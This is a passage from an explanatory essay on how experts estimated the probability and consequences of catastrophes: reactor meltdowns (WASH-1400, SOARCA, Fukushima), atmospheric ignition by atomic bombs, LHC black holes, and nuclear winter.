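Before his team had done much fault-tree analysis, Rasmussen told the AEC that a core melt with serious health effects had a probability of about one in a million. The 1974 draft of his study put the overall probability of an accident at 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year, and the final version gave 1 in 20,000 for a core melt. According to Wellock, the figure surprised even Rasmussen. Small leaks, human error and failures with a common cause contributed most to the risk, while regulators had designed their rules around the sudden break of the largest pipe.

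WASH-1400 estimated much milder consequences for most accidents, with no short-term deaths from a typical core melt. For the worst outcome, CCNR's *Rasmussen and the CANDU Reactor* lists 3,300 prompt deaths and 45,000 cases of radiation sickness. The death toll is almost the same as in WASH-740, which considered a much smaller reactor, but WASH-1400 put the probability of this outcome at one in a billion per reactor-year.

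In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a small valve that had stuck open. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Critics had nearly discredited WASH-1400 by then, and NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a post on the agency's history, credits the accident with restoring its reputation. Worst-case analysis of the largest pipe break had overstated the usual damage and drawn attention away from more likely causes of a meltdown.

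### The Lewis committee

Most readers of WASH-1400 read only its executive summary, in which the NRC stated that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to cause large numbers of deaths. The comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident, and it treated the unmeasured probabilities of reactor accidents as comparable to well-measured risks such as air crashes.

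No commercial reactor had melted down when the physicist Harold Lewis and his committee reviewed the study in 1978. But the largest reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years, which supports only a weak upper bound on the meltdown rate. If meltdowns happened once in 100 reactor-years, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 300, so a much higher rate was implausible. The study's lower estimate of 1 in 20,000 depended on its event and fault trees.

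Lewis and colleagues approved of the method but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. Some were too high because the study used cautious regulatory assumptions and gave no credit for improvisation. Operators had improvised at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, when a worker looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to cables. The fire disabled one reactor's emergency cooling, and the operators used other pumps to keep the core covered. Other flaws pushed the probabilities down. The study treated common causes of failure inadequately, and Lewis and colleagues did not believe its conclusion that fires and earthquakes add almost nothing to the risk. Rasmussen's team had also examined only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others, many of which lacked an automatic pump shutdown that cut one calculated melt probability by a factor of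 ten.

The committee was sure that the uncertainty ranges were far too narrow. Its most striking example concerns three neighbouring control rods that all fail to enter the core. A single rod fails once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, all three fail together once in a trillion attempts. If one failure in a hundred involves all three rods, they fail together once in a million attempts. The WASH-1400 team used one in a trillion as the lower bound and one in a million as the upper bound, then took the square root of their product to get one in a billion.

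Lewis and colleagues called the arbitrariness of this mind-boggling. The ordinary average of the two figures is 1 in 2 million, 500 times the published figure, and it is the right average to use because either model may be correct. Even someone who gave the common-cause model only a 10% chance of being correct would have to report 1 in 10 million, 100 times the published figure.

The committee preferred an estimate based on experience. During a test at an American-designed reactor in Germany, staff found that the scram system did not work. That was one failure in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, such a fault stays hidden for two weeks on average, so a scram system is out of order about 6 times in 100,000 when needed. This is four to five times the WASH-1400 estimate and about 25 billion times General Electric's.

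Too narrow a range also makes the probability itself look too small. WASH-1400 gave medians with an uncertainty of a factor of 5 either way. If the uncertainty is lognormal and the factor of 5 marks the 5th and 95th percentiles, the average is 1.6 times the median, or about 1 in 12,000 for a core melt. If the factor should have been 30, the average would be 8.5 times the same median, or about 1 in 2,400, which is five times higher.

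The industry's reply, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, concedes that the error bars in WASH-1400 were too small by a factor of 13, but argues that the average was most likely 12 times too high and at worst a little under 4 times too low. Critics outside the industry think analysts underestimate the risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* criticizes analysts for assuming that plants always follow the safety rules, have no design flaws and suffer no damage from ageing, although inspectors report more than a thousand violations a year.

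### Putting the caution in the result

A regulator can use probabilities and still calculate each accident with deliberately pessimistic inputs. After hearings that began in 1972, the AEC issued emergency cooling rules that require such inputs. The metal tubes that hold the fuel must stay below 2,200°F (1,204°C) after any pipe break, and the rules fix many of the inputs used to calculate that temperature. For example, the analyst must assume that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power and that radioactive decay gives off 20% more heat than the standard value. Together these two assumptions raise the calculated decay heat by 22%, and the other assumptions compound the effect, as exposure factors do at a Superfund site.

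By 1988, years of experiments had shown that the existing method gave temperatures well above the realistic ones, and owners were restricting how they ran their reactors to satisfy a calculation rather than to avoid a real danger. That year the NRC began to let owners use realistic inputs instead, provided the analysis also states the uncertainty and shows with high probability (95% in the NRC's guidance) that the temperature stays within the limit. Owners may still use the older method.

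In a common version of the new method, the analyst simulates the accident 59 times on a computer, each time drawing a random value for every uncertain input. The chance that all 59 results fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The analyst can therefore be more than 95% confident that the highest result is above the 95th percentile, and compares that result with the limit. The calculation is still cautious, but the analyst adds the caution only once, at the end, where everyone can see how large it is.

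The other reason for the change was that cautious inputs can hide what would really happen. In a small leak, water boils in the core and the froth rises around the fuel. More heat makes more bubbles and a higher froth, which may keep the tops of the fuel rods wet for longer. An analyst who adds heat to be cautious can therefore calculate a lower peak temperature than a realistic analysis would give. Cautious inputs may also lead to errors in the order or timing of events, and operators who train on such a calculation will expect a real accident to unfold differently from how it would.

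Worst-case assumptions can also affect the equipment. The standard worst case combines the largest pipe break with a loss of power from the grid, so emergency diesel generators had to start from cold within about ten seconds. Plants tested this repeatedly, and in the 1980s the NRC concluded that cold fast starts were wearing out the engines and encouraged plants to do fewer of them. The tests had been making the generators less reliable in every accident, including the more likely ones in which a slower start would be enough.

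### SOARCA

In 2012 the NRC published the State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA), which realistically modelled what happens after a reactor's cooling fails. It simulated severe accidents at two plants, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania and Surry in Virginia, and compared the results mainly with a 1982 study by Sandia National Laboratories. CCNR's *Figures From The CRAC-2 Report* describes the Sandia study as assuming a worst-case meltdown.

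In Sandia's largest release, radioactive material started to escape 90 minutes after the accident began, and 67% of the core's caesium got out. In the SOARCA accidents, the release usually started many hours later, and no more than about 2% of the caesium escaped, even if the operators' emergency measures failed. Most of the material settled on surfaces or dissolved in water inside the plant, and most people nearby had time to leave. SOARCA found essentially no early deaths. For someone living within ten miles, the added risk of a fatal cancer was around 1 in 10,000 if the accident happened.

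Part of the gap comes from the choice of accidents. Sandia's figure is for the worst release it considered, while the NRC chose the SOARCA accidents mainly because they were among the more probable ones, with estimated frequencies from about 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 30 million per reactor-year. SOARCA therefore doesn't show that a very large release is impossible. It also left out the pools that hold used fuel and accidents that involve several reactors at once.

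### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off power from the grid to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The running reactors shut down and the emergency diesel generators started, as designed, but a tsunami reached the plant within an hour.

The original 1960s design of the Fukushima Daiichi plant assumed a tsunami of 3.1 m, and the owner, TEPCO, later raised the figure to 5.7 m and then to 6.1 m. The ground around reactors 1 to 4 was 10 m above sea level, and the 2011 tsunami reached 14 to 15 m there. The water flooded generators, switchboards and batteries, and 12 of the 13 emergency generators stopped supplying power. The cores of reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted.

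At Fukushima Daiichi, 12 of the 13 emergency generators failed together because the tsunami reached the electrical equipment. If each generator failed once in 100 demands, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least 12 would be about 1 in 10²³. Because the failures shared a cause, the relevant probability was that of a wave high enough to reach the equipment. Once such a wave came, the number of generators hardly mattered. The one that kept running was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood on ground 3 m higher. It supplied reactors 5 and 6, which survived.

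TEPCO got its 5.7 m figure by taking known earthquakes, varying their location and angle, and keeping the highest wave. This gave a worst case, but only for the earthquakes on the list. In 2008 the company's own engineers calculated a wave of 15.7 m by assuming that an earthquake like one in 1896, which had struck further north, could also occur off Fukushima. Managers asked for more study and did not raise the defences. Using a conservative value for each input does not give an upper bound if the list of causes is incomplete, as it was in Illinois, where the assessors had not thought of the fish that visitors ate.

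The release was closer to SOARCA than to the older worst cases. Roughly 1 to 3% of the caesium in the three cores escaped into the air, and nobody died of acute radiation sickness. The wind also helped by blowing mostly out to sea. But more than 2,000 people, many of them old or ill, died from the strain of evacuation and displacement, so a count of radiation deaths leaves out most of the harm.

The NRC responded by requiring American plants to keep portable pumps and generators, protected from floods and earthquakes. Plants must also be able to cool their fuel after losing all normal and emergency AC power for any reason, so the requirements do not depend on predicting what will cause the next accident.

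### Five melted cores

Commercial reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Leaving out some smaller, early accidents, five reactors have had a severe core melt: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one melt per 4,000 reactor-years. Because the Fukushima melts shared a cause, it is fairer to count them as one accident, which gives one accident per 7,000 reactor-years or so.

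WASH-1400's figure of 1 in 20,000 looks somewhat low, though it was an estimate for American reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design. Three accidents are also too few to establish the rate, since anything from 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 32,000 would fit them reasonably well. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981) had concluded that the estimate could not be too low. One of its comparisons relied on the record of US Navy reactors, whose relevance Lewis and colleagues had questioned. The three accidents are much harder to reconcile with the old one-in-a-million figure, which would make the chance of three or more by now only a little over one in a million.

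The early estimates of deaths, by contrast, were too high. Chernobyl is the closest real accident to the one in WASH-740, because the reactor had no Western-style containment building and released about a third of its caesium. About 30 people, all plant workers and firefighters, died within a few months. Estimates of later cancer deaths run into the thousands, but neither toll is comparable to 45,000 prompt deaths. So the AEC's worst cases overstated the immediate deaths, and the experts who called such accidents one-in-a-million events underestimated their frequency. These errors don't cancel out for someone who needs only one of the numbers, such as an official planning an evacuation.

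American rules are changing again. In Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, President Trump accused the NRC of protecting people from the most remote risks without regard to the cost, and gave it until November 2026 to finish revising its regulations. He also told it to reconsider the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, even at the smallest doses. That dispute is about cancers that appear decades later, so the low number of early deaths can't settle it. A regulator can safely ignore remote risks only if someone has estimated their probabilities well, and estimates in the dispute over failed scrams ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 400 trillion.

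## Igniting the atmosphere and colliding particles: worst cases used to prove safety

If a disaster would not happen even with every uncertain quantity at its most dangerous value, nobody has to estimate its probability. Physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, used this reasoning to argue that a bomb could not set the atmosphere on fire.

In 1942, when about eight physicists were meeting in Berkeley to discuss the atomic bomb, Edward Teller asked whether it could ignite the atmosphere. The explosion would make the surrounding air extremely hot, and nitrogen nuclei in that air might react with each other and release enough energy to heat the next layer of air, and so on around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of Los Alamos, was alarmed enough to travel to see his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, later the laboratory's chief theorist,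 calculated that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely", as he told Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). The army exploded the first bomb, in the Trinity test of July 1945, without that measurement. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the safety argument in a secret report a year later.

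### Gains and losses in a ball of hot air

In air this hot, the atoms have lost their electrons. Two nitrogen nuclei repel each other because both have a positive charge, but if they collide fast enough, they can touch and form other nuclei, such as magnesium and helium. These fragments fly off with up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy, while a molecule of ordinary air has about 0.04 electronvolts. The fragments heat the other nuclei, which heat the electrons. When a nucleus deflects an electron, the electron gives off X-rays, which mostly escape because the air is transparent to them.

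The fire can spread only if the reactions supply energy faster than the X-rays carry it away. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore calculated, for a range of temperatures,

safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second

and the fire goes out wherever this is greater than 1. When they didn't know a quantity, they deliberately exaggerated the danger.

| Unknown | Assumption in the 1946 report | Why it favours ignition |
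|---|---|---|
| Energy from each reaction | 17.7 MeV every time | Other reactions release less usable energy |
| How often colliding nuclei react | Every time they touch | Many collisions cause no reaction |
| Electrical repulsion | Ignored in one of two versions | Repulsion keeps slower nuclei apart |
| Where the energy goes | It stays where the reaction happens | Some fragments fly out of the hot region |

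Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The safety factor fell as the air got hotter, to a low of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. Bombs heat the air to only a few million degrees, according to Wiescher and Langanke.

Air at 10 MeV would also have to fill a ball at least 57 m in radius, because the fragments would escape from a smaller one before sharing much of their energy. Heating that much air would require more than 1,000 tonnes of uranium or plutonium to split completely, with no energy wasted, whereas little more than 1 kg split in the Trinity bomb.

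A margin of 1.6 is still rather small when human survival is at stake, but the report gives another argument. In a large ball of hot air, the X-rays hit electrons on the way out and take energy from them. The fire would therefore lose energy faster as it grew and go out within a few hundred metres.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller asked for more work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. They could not rule out a more complicated kind of burning, and they thought that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through its shock and radioactive contamination.

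In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how nitrogen nuclei react with each other, without telling the experimenters why. The nuclei reacted less often than the 1946 report assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated what it would take to ignite the oceans. The water would need about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it has, and the bomb would have to be 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded.

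The 1946 report missed one reaction, in which nitrogen absorbs some of the many neutrons a bomb releases and turns into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, bomb tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. The omission did not affect the report's conclusion, because the reaction releases far too little energy to start a fire. Wiescher told Advanced Science News, in *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth’s atmosphere on fire?* (2024), that the early bomb testers did not know how reliable their models were, although the models turned out to be pretty good.

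### The odds attributed to Compton

The probability that writers often quote for this disaster comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for a newspaper supplement in 1959. In Horgan's account, she reported that Compton approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million. The science magazine Nautilus gives the figure as three in a million, about nine times as high, and describes it as the limit above which Compton would have stopped the project.

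Nautilus also doubts how much of the interview took place, since many of Compton's quotes repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that ignition was impossible, not a matter of probabilities. The 1946 report contains no probability either. A safety factor of 1.6 means only that the losses exceed the gains by 60%.

### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

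The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, collides protons at very high energies. Before it opened, some people feared that it might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth.

The usual reply is that nature has already done the experiment. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, hit the Earth all the time. The LHC was designed to collide two protons head-on with a combined energy of 14 TeV (trillion electronvolts). A cosmic ray hits a proton that is standing still, so most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. For an equally violent collision it needs

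(14 TeV)² ÷ (2 × 0.00094 TeV) ≈ 100,000 TeV

where 0.00094 TeV is the energy equivalent of a proton's mass. Many cosmic rays have more than that. Over the Earth's history they have caused roughly 100,000 times as many such collisions as the LHC will in its lifetime, and the Earth is still here.

This argument has two gaps. First, a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving at almost the speed of light, and if it had no electric charge it could pass straight through the Earth. The LHC's beams travel in opposite directions, so a black hole made there might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. Second, as Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, nobody can observe that their own planet has been destroyed. Even if such disasters were common, everyone alive would be living on a planet that had survived.

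Giddings and Mangano closed both gaps in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). For the LHC to destroy the Earth with a black hole, all of these would have to be true:

1. Gravity is much stronger at very short distances than standard physics implies, so that the LHC can make black holes at all.
2. The black holes don't evaporate, although several physical theories imply that they would do so almost at once.
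3. They nevertheless lose their electric charge. If they kept it, the Earth would have stopped the ones that cosmic rays made, and they would have swallowed it long ago.
4. They grow fast enough to swallow the Earth within its natural lifetime.

Physicists have good reasons to reject the second and third conditions, but Giddings and Mangano granted the first three for the sake of argument and examined the fourth. In some versions of the theory, the black hole would grow so slowly that the Earth would outlast it. In the versions where it would grow faster, it would also grow quickly inside a white dwarf, the burnt-out core of a star, which packs roughly the mass of the Sun into the volume of the Earth and is dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. Black holes made by cosmic rays should therefore have destroyed white dwarfs, yet astronomers see some that are billions of years old. This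 evidence also avoids the problem of lucky planets, because we could be alive to notice that old white dwarfs were missing.

Neutron stars are even denser, but their magnetic fields can slow cosmic rays so much that the collisions are weaker than those at the LHC. Some white dwarfs have the same problem. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dispute, explains that Giddings and Mangano ended up relying on eight white dwarfs with a suitable mass, age and magnetic field.

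In this argument, it is cautious to assume that a black hole would grow quickly inside the Earth but slowly inside a white dwarf. Assuming fast growth in the white dwarf would make the star's survival seem more reassuring than it should be.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Giddings and Mangano did not publish a probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. It objects that when an estimated chance of disaster is this low, the chance that the estimate is wrong is much higher. Even if there were only a one in a billion chance of a flaw in the argument, and a one in a billion chance of disaster if there were one, the risk would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times Mangano's figure.

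Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this objection into a formula:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

A safety report supplies only P(disaster | argument sound). Suppose that this is one in a billion, that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that the chance of disaster would be 1 in 1,000 if it were flawed. Then

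P(disaster) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The physicists who assessed an earlier American collider used an argument with about 30 steps to put the risk from one kind of exotic matter at less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is more than a million times the risk they reported.

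That collider ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the problem of lucky planets in its safety case. They corrected the argument and still found a risk of less than one in a trillion per year, so this flaw did not mean the collider was dangerous.

How much a possible flaw matters depends on the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, which is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Here the report's figure is still one in a billion and the chance of a flaw is still 1 in 1,000:

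| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |

In the bottom row the possibility of a flaw only doubles the risk. If a proof of safety fails, we are back to whatever we would have believed without it. Finding a fault in a proof that dropping a pencil can't destroy the world would not make pencils dangerous. Ord and colleagues accept this for pencils, where no plausible mechanism leads to disaster and not dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause one, but they think colliders are different. For illustration, they suppose that society would accept an expected 1,000 deaths from the LHC, when a disaster would kill the 6.5 billion people then alive. To stay within that limit, even with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw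 would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no substantive argument for a figure that low.

Someone might suspect a flaw in this reasoning too. Ord and colleagues reply that even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion is right, a 10% chance that the risk is one in a million still makes the overall risk about one in 10 million.

A second, independent safety argument makes it less likely that every argument is flawed, which is a strength of Giddings and Mangano's approach. If the arguments about evaporation, electric charge and white dwarfs each had an independent 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be 1 in a million. If a tenth of the flaws came from a mistake shared by all three, such as an error in the theory of gravity they rely on, that chance would rise to about 1 in 1,000. A third argument from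 similar physics adds little protection against such a mistake.

### Castle Bravo

Assumptions that favour disaster also leave room for some errors. If X-ray losses were 20% lower than the 1946 report estimated, the safety factor would fall from 1.6 to about 1.3, and the air still would not burn. But exaggerating the known reactions doesn't necessarily allow for a reaction nobody has thought of.

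On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in the Pacific, in a test named Castle Bravo. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, Brookings' *Castle Bravo* as 5 to 6, and Ord and colleagues as 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and contaminated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

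The designers were counting on lithium-6, which made up 40% of the lithium in the fuel, and expected little from the rest, which was lithium-7. But fast neutrons turned the lithium-7 into helium and tritium, an excellent fusion fuel, according to *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People* in The National Interest.

Castle Bravo shows that expert physicists with a great deal at stake can miss an important reaction. The ignition report also missed a neutron reaction, but that one happened to be harmless. Bravo is not a case of a failed worst-case proof, because its predicted yield was an estimate and not a proof of safety. If its designers had set every known contribution to the yield at its highest plausible value, they might have predicted the actual 15 megatons, but only by luck.

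### Why the method works in only one direction

The ignition report compares an upper bound on the energy gain with a lower bound on the energy loss. The bound on the gain is smaller, so the true gain must be less than the true loss. If the calculated loss had instead been half the calculated gain, a safety factor of 0.5, the result would not have shown whether the real atmosphere could ignite, because the true gain could still have been much smaller than its upper bound. The physicists would have needed to measure the reactions before they knew whether to worry. The EPA's tiered assessments of polluted sites use the same logic.

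An argument meant to prove danger has to use assumptions that favour safety. Astronomers who want to show that an approaching asteroid will destroy a city should assume the smallest size, the lowest density and the slowest speed that fit the observations. If the city is destroyed even then, more realistic values would only increase the damage. Someone who assumes the largest, densest and fastest asteroid has shown only that the observations don't rule out a disaster.

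A proof of safety can even use assumptions that could never be true together. Nitrogen nuclei can't both react every time they touch and ignore their electrical repulsion, but if air wouldn't burn under these impossible conditions, it won't burn under possible ones. An argument that disaster could happen needs premises that could all be true together, because an impossible combination doesn't describe anything that could happen.

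A worst-case proof of safety still needs a complete list of mechanisms, and its author has to know whether a higher or lower value of each quantity is more dangerous, which is not always obvious. A larger ball of hot air keeps in more of the fragments' energy, which helps the fire, but it also loses more energy when X-rays hit electrons. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had to calculate both effects, much as a reactor analyst has to check whether extra heat raises the peak temperature after a small leak.

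The formula for flawed arguments also limits how certain anyone can be of catastrophe. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument lowers an extremely high probability just as it raises an extremely low one. Suppose someone argues in ten steps that a catastrophe is 99.9% certain, and each step independently has a 2% chance of a hidden error. The chance that all ten steps are free of errors is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. If the chance of catastrophe is 20% when the argument is flawed, the overall probability is 0.999 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.18, or about 85%. For the overall probability to reach even 99%, the chance of a flaw anywhere in the argument could be little more than 1%. The same doubts would change an estimate of 10% much less, raising it only to about 12%.

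## Nuclear winter: a long chain whose links can be measured

A nuclear bomb can't set the air on fire, but it can set a city on fire. If many cities burned at once, their soot might rise into the stratosphere, the dry layer of air above the weather, and dim the sun for years. Harvests could then fail even in countries far from the war. Researchers call this nuclear winter. To estimate how many people it would kill, they need a figure for each of these links:

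1. the number and yield of the weapons
2. the targets
3. the fuel that burns
4. the soot that the fires produce
5. the share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere
6. the time it stays there
7. the cooling
8. the loss of crops
9. the help that people get from trade, stored food and changes in farming
10. the deaths

The first five links determine the mass of soot:

soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of the fuel that burns × soot per kilogram burned × share lofted

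The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, uses this formula without the last factor. The formula comes from research on wildfires.

### The TTAPS study and its revisions

In 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published a study known by their initials, TTAPS. Their main case was a war between the superpowers with a total yield of 5,000 megatons. The National Academies break down the amount of smoke as follows.

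| Fires | Area (km²) | Fuel burned per m² | Smoke as a share of fuel | Smoke (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centres | 12,000 | 100 kg | 1.1% | 14 |
| Suburbs and other urban areas | 230,000 | 15 kg | 3.4% | 116 |
| Forest and grassland | 500,000 | 5 kg | 3.2% | 80 |
| Oil and gas | – | – | 5% | 15 |

About 30% of this smoke was soot, or black carbon, which absorbs sunlight strongly. Only about 5% of the smoke went straight into the stratosphere. TTAPS calculated that temperatures in the middle of the northern continents would fall by about 35°C, to −23°C, and that thick smoke would last three or four weeks. The model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds or oceans, so TTAPS had to allow for the warmth of the sea separately.

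Later studies still predicted cooling but gave different estimates. In 1985 a committee of the National Research Council estimated 180 million tonnes of smoke (20 to 650 million across its scenarios) and cooling of 10–20°C. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found milder effects. They considered the most apocalyptic conclusions extremely improbable. In 1990 Turco and his co-authors revised their own estimate to an average summer cooling of 10–20°C on land in northern mid-latitudes, and up to 35°C in some places.

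In 1991, Sagan warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might damage harvests in South Asia, but the smoke stayed low and rain soon removed it. The fires were only a partial test, because we can learn little from them about how high a firestorm in a city would lift its smoke.

The more recent estimates are worse in that the cold lasts for years instead of weeks. In 2007 the climatologist Alan Robock and two colleagues used a modern climate model to simulate 150 million tonnes of soot in the upper air. The global average temperature fell by 7–8°C and was still 4°C below normal ten years later. We can't compare this global average directly with the TTAPS figure, which is for continental interiors. The soot stays up because sunlight heats it, and the warm air around it rises and carries it above the rain that would have washed it out.

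### A hundred Hiroshima-size bombs

If soot can lift itself, a small war might be enough. *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock, Oman and colleagues, 2007) modelled a war in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 bombs of 15 kilotons over densely populated cities. Together, the 100 bombs have less than 0.03% of the explosive yield of the world's arsenal. Toon's group had estimated the amount of soot by assuming that each bomb burns 13 km², as at Hiroshima, and that there are 11 tonnes of fuel per inhabitant.

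With 5 million tonnes of soot, the simulated world cooled by up to 1.25°C and had about 10% less rain and snow. The effects lasted roughly ten years. The amount of soot depends heavily on the targets. When Toon's group applied the same scenario to 13 countries, it ranged from 0.85 million tonnes for Israel to 5.2 million for China.

Estimates of how long the soot stays up also differ. *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills, Toon and colleagues, 2014) calculates that soot takes 8.7 years to fall to 37% of its starting mass, while earlier studies gave 4 to 6.5 years. After a decade, 32% would remain by the newer figure and 8% to 21% by the older ones. Volcanic particles fall to 37% in about two years, but they mostly reflect sunlight and don't lift themselves as soot does.

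### The Los Alamos simulation

Toon's group had not simulated the fires, but Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos did in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), which uses the same India–Pakistan scenario. They modelled the fireball, the spread of the flames and the rise of the smoke over a generic American suburb. In their more severe version, in which the blast leaves no rubble to smother the fire, 100 bombs produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot. But in their simulations only 0.20–0.24 million tonnes rose above 12 km, roughly the height where weather stops. They found no statistically significant change in temperature, sunlight or rainfall.

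They also put 5 million tonnes of soot directly into the stratosphere of their own climate model, and the temperature fell by as much as 2°C. The two groups therefore largely agree about how much the soot would cool the climate if it reached the stratosphere, but disagree about whether it would get there.

The two sides' totals for the soot produced look similar, but they rest on very different assumptions. The Los Alamos group assumed only about 10 kg of fuel per square metre, compared with roughly 160 kg for the other side, but it also assumed that all the carbon in the burning fuel became soot. According to the National Academies, this is equivalent to 1,000 g of soot per kilogram of fuel, while a later study by Toon's group used 20 g. With measured values, the soot in the Los Alamos simulation would have had a negligible effect on the climate.

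In a 2019 comment, Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen objected that the suburb contained too little fuel for a firestorm, in which many fires merge under one powerful column of rising air. They also objected that the simulation stopped after 40 minutes, although the fire at Hiroshima burned for hours. The Los Alamos group had already argued that Indian and Pakistani cities are largely concrete and would not burn like Hiroshima or Hamburg, and it defended its conclusion in *Reply to comment by Robock et al.* (2019).

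A third team, at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, tried both amounts of fuel (Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*). With 10 kg per square metre, the soot stayed low in the atmosphere and soon disappeared, with no global effect. With fires in dense urban areas, the team found a cooling of 1–1.5°C, as ZME Science reports. A large part of the dispute therefore depends on how much there is to burn in Karachi or Mumbai, which somebody could measure.

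To prove that a regional war can't cause nuclear winter, a study would have to set every uncertain link at the dangerous end of its range, as the calculation about igniting the atmosphere did. The Los Alamos study by Reisner and colleagues, which is sometimes quoted as such a proof, did this for soot per kilogram and for rubble, but it used the fuel in a suburb, which is not an upper bound for a city centre. Robock and Toon's scenario has the opposite limitation as a forecast, because it puts every bomb on a crowded target and assumes that every target burns fiercely.

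### Measuring the fires

Surveys of buildings give a rough idea of how much fuel a city contains. Houses in the Indian city of Kanpur contain an average of 30 kg of fuel per square metre of floor, according to one survey that the National Academies cite. If buildings had four storeys and covered 30% of the ground, both guesses, this would come to 30 × 4 × 0.3 = 36 kg per square metre of city. American cities average 14–21 kg. Estimates for Hamburg before its firestorm in 1943 are around 150 kg or more.

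A common rule is that a firestorm needs at least 40 kg of fuel per square metre, light winds, half the buildings alight at once and an area of at least 1.3 km². The fuel threshold is not very certain, since it comes from the estimate for Hiroshima, which had the least fuel of the well-studied firestorms. Nagasaki's fire covered only about a quarter of the area of Hiroshima's, perhaps because of hills, firebreaks and a shortage of fuel. The National Academies consider it unlikely that every explosion would start a mass fire, although many studies assume this.

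Researchers have measured about 0.5 g of soot per kilogram of fuel in forest fires, 7.7 g in burning buildings and 39–53 g in burning oil. Toon's group chose 20 g as an average for cities under nuclear attack. That is 2.6 times the figure for buildings, though a city also contains fuel tanks and plastics.

The Australian wildfires of 2019–20 provide some evidence on lofting. Satellite data suggest that they produced about 7.5 million tonnes of fine particles, of which about 1.1 million, or 15%, reached the stratosphere. Both figures are so uncertain that the National Academies simulated the whole range and got an average share of 28%, give or take 27 percentage points. The average is higher than 15% because the share becomes very large when the simulated total is small.

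Some of the Australian smoke then climbed as high as 35 km, although only about 2% of it was soot. This is strong evidence for the self-lifting mechanism. However, some simulations of nuclear war have assumed that all the smoke in the stratosphere is soot, so the simulated smoke rises faster and stays up longer than a realistic mixture would.

### Three links at central and high values

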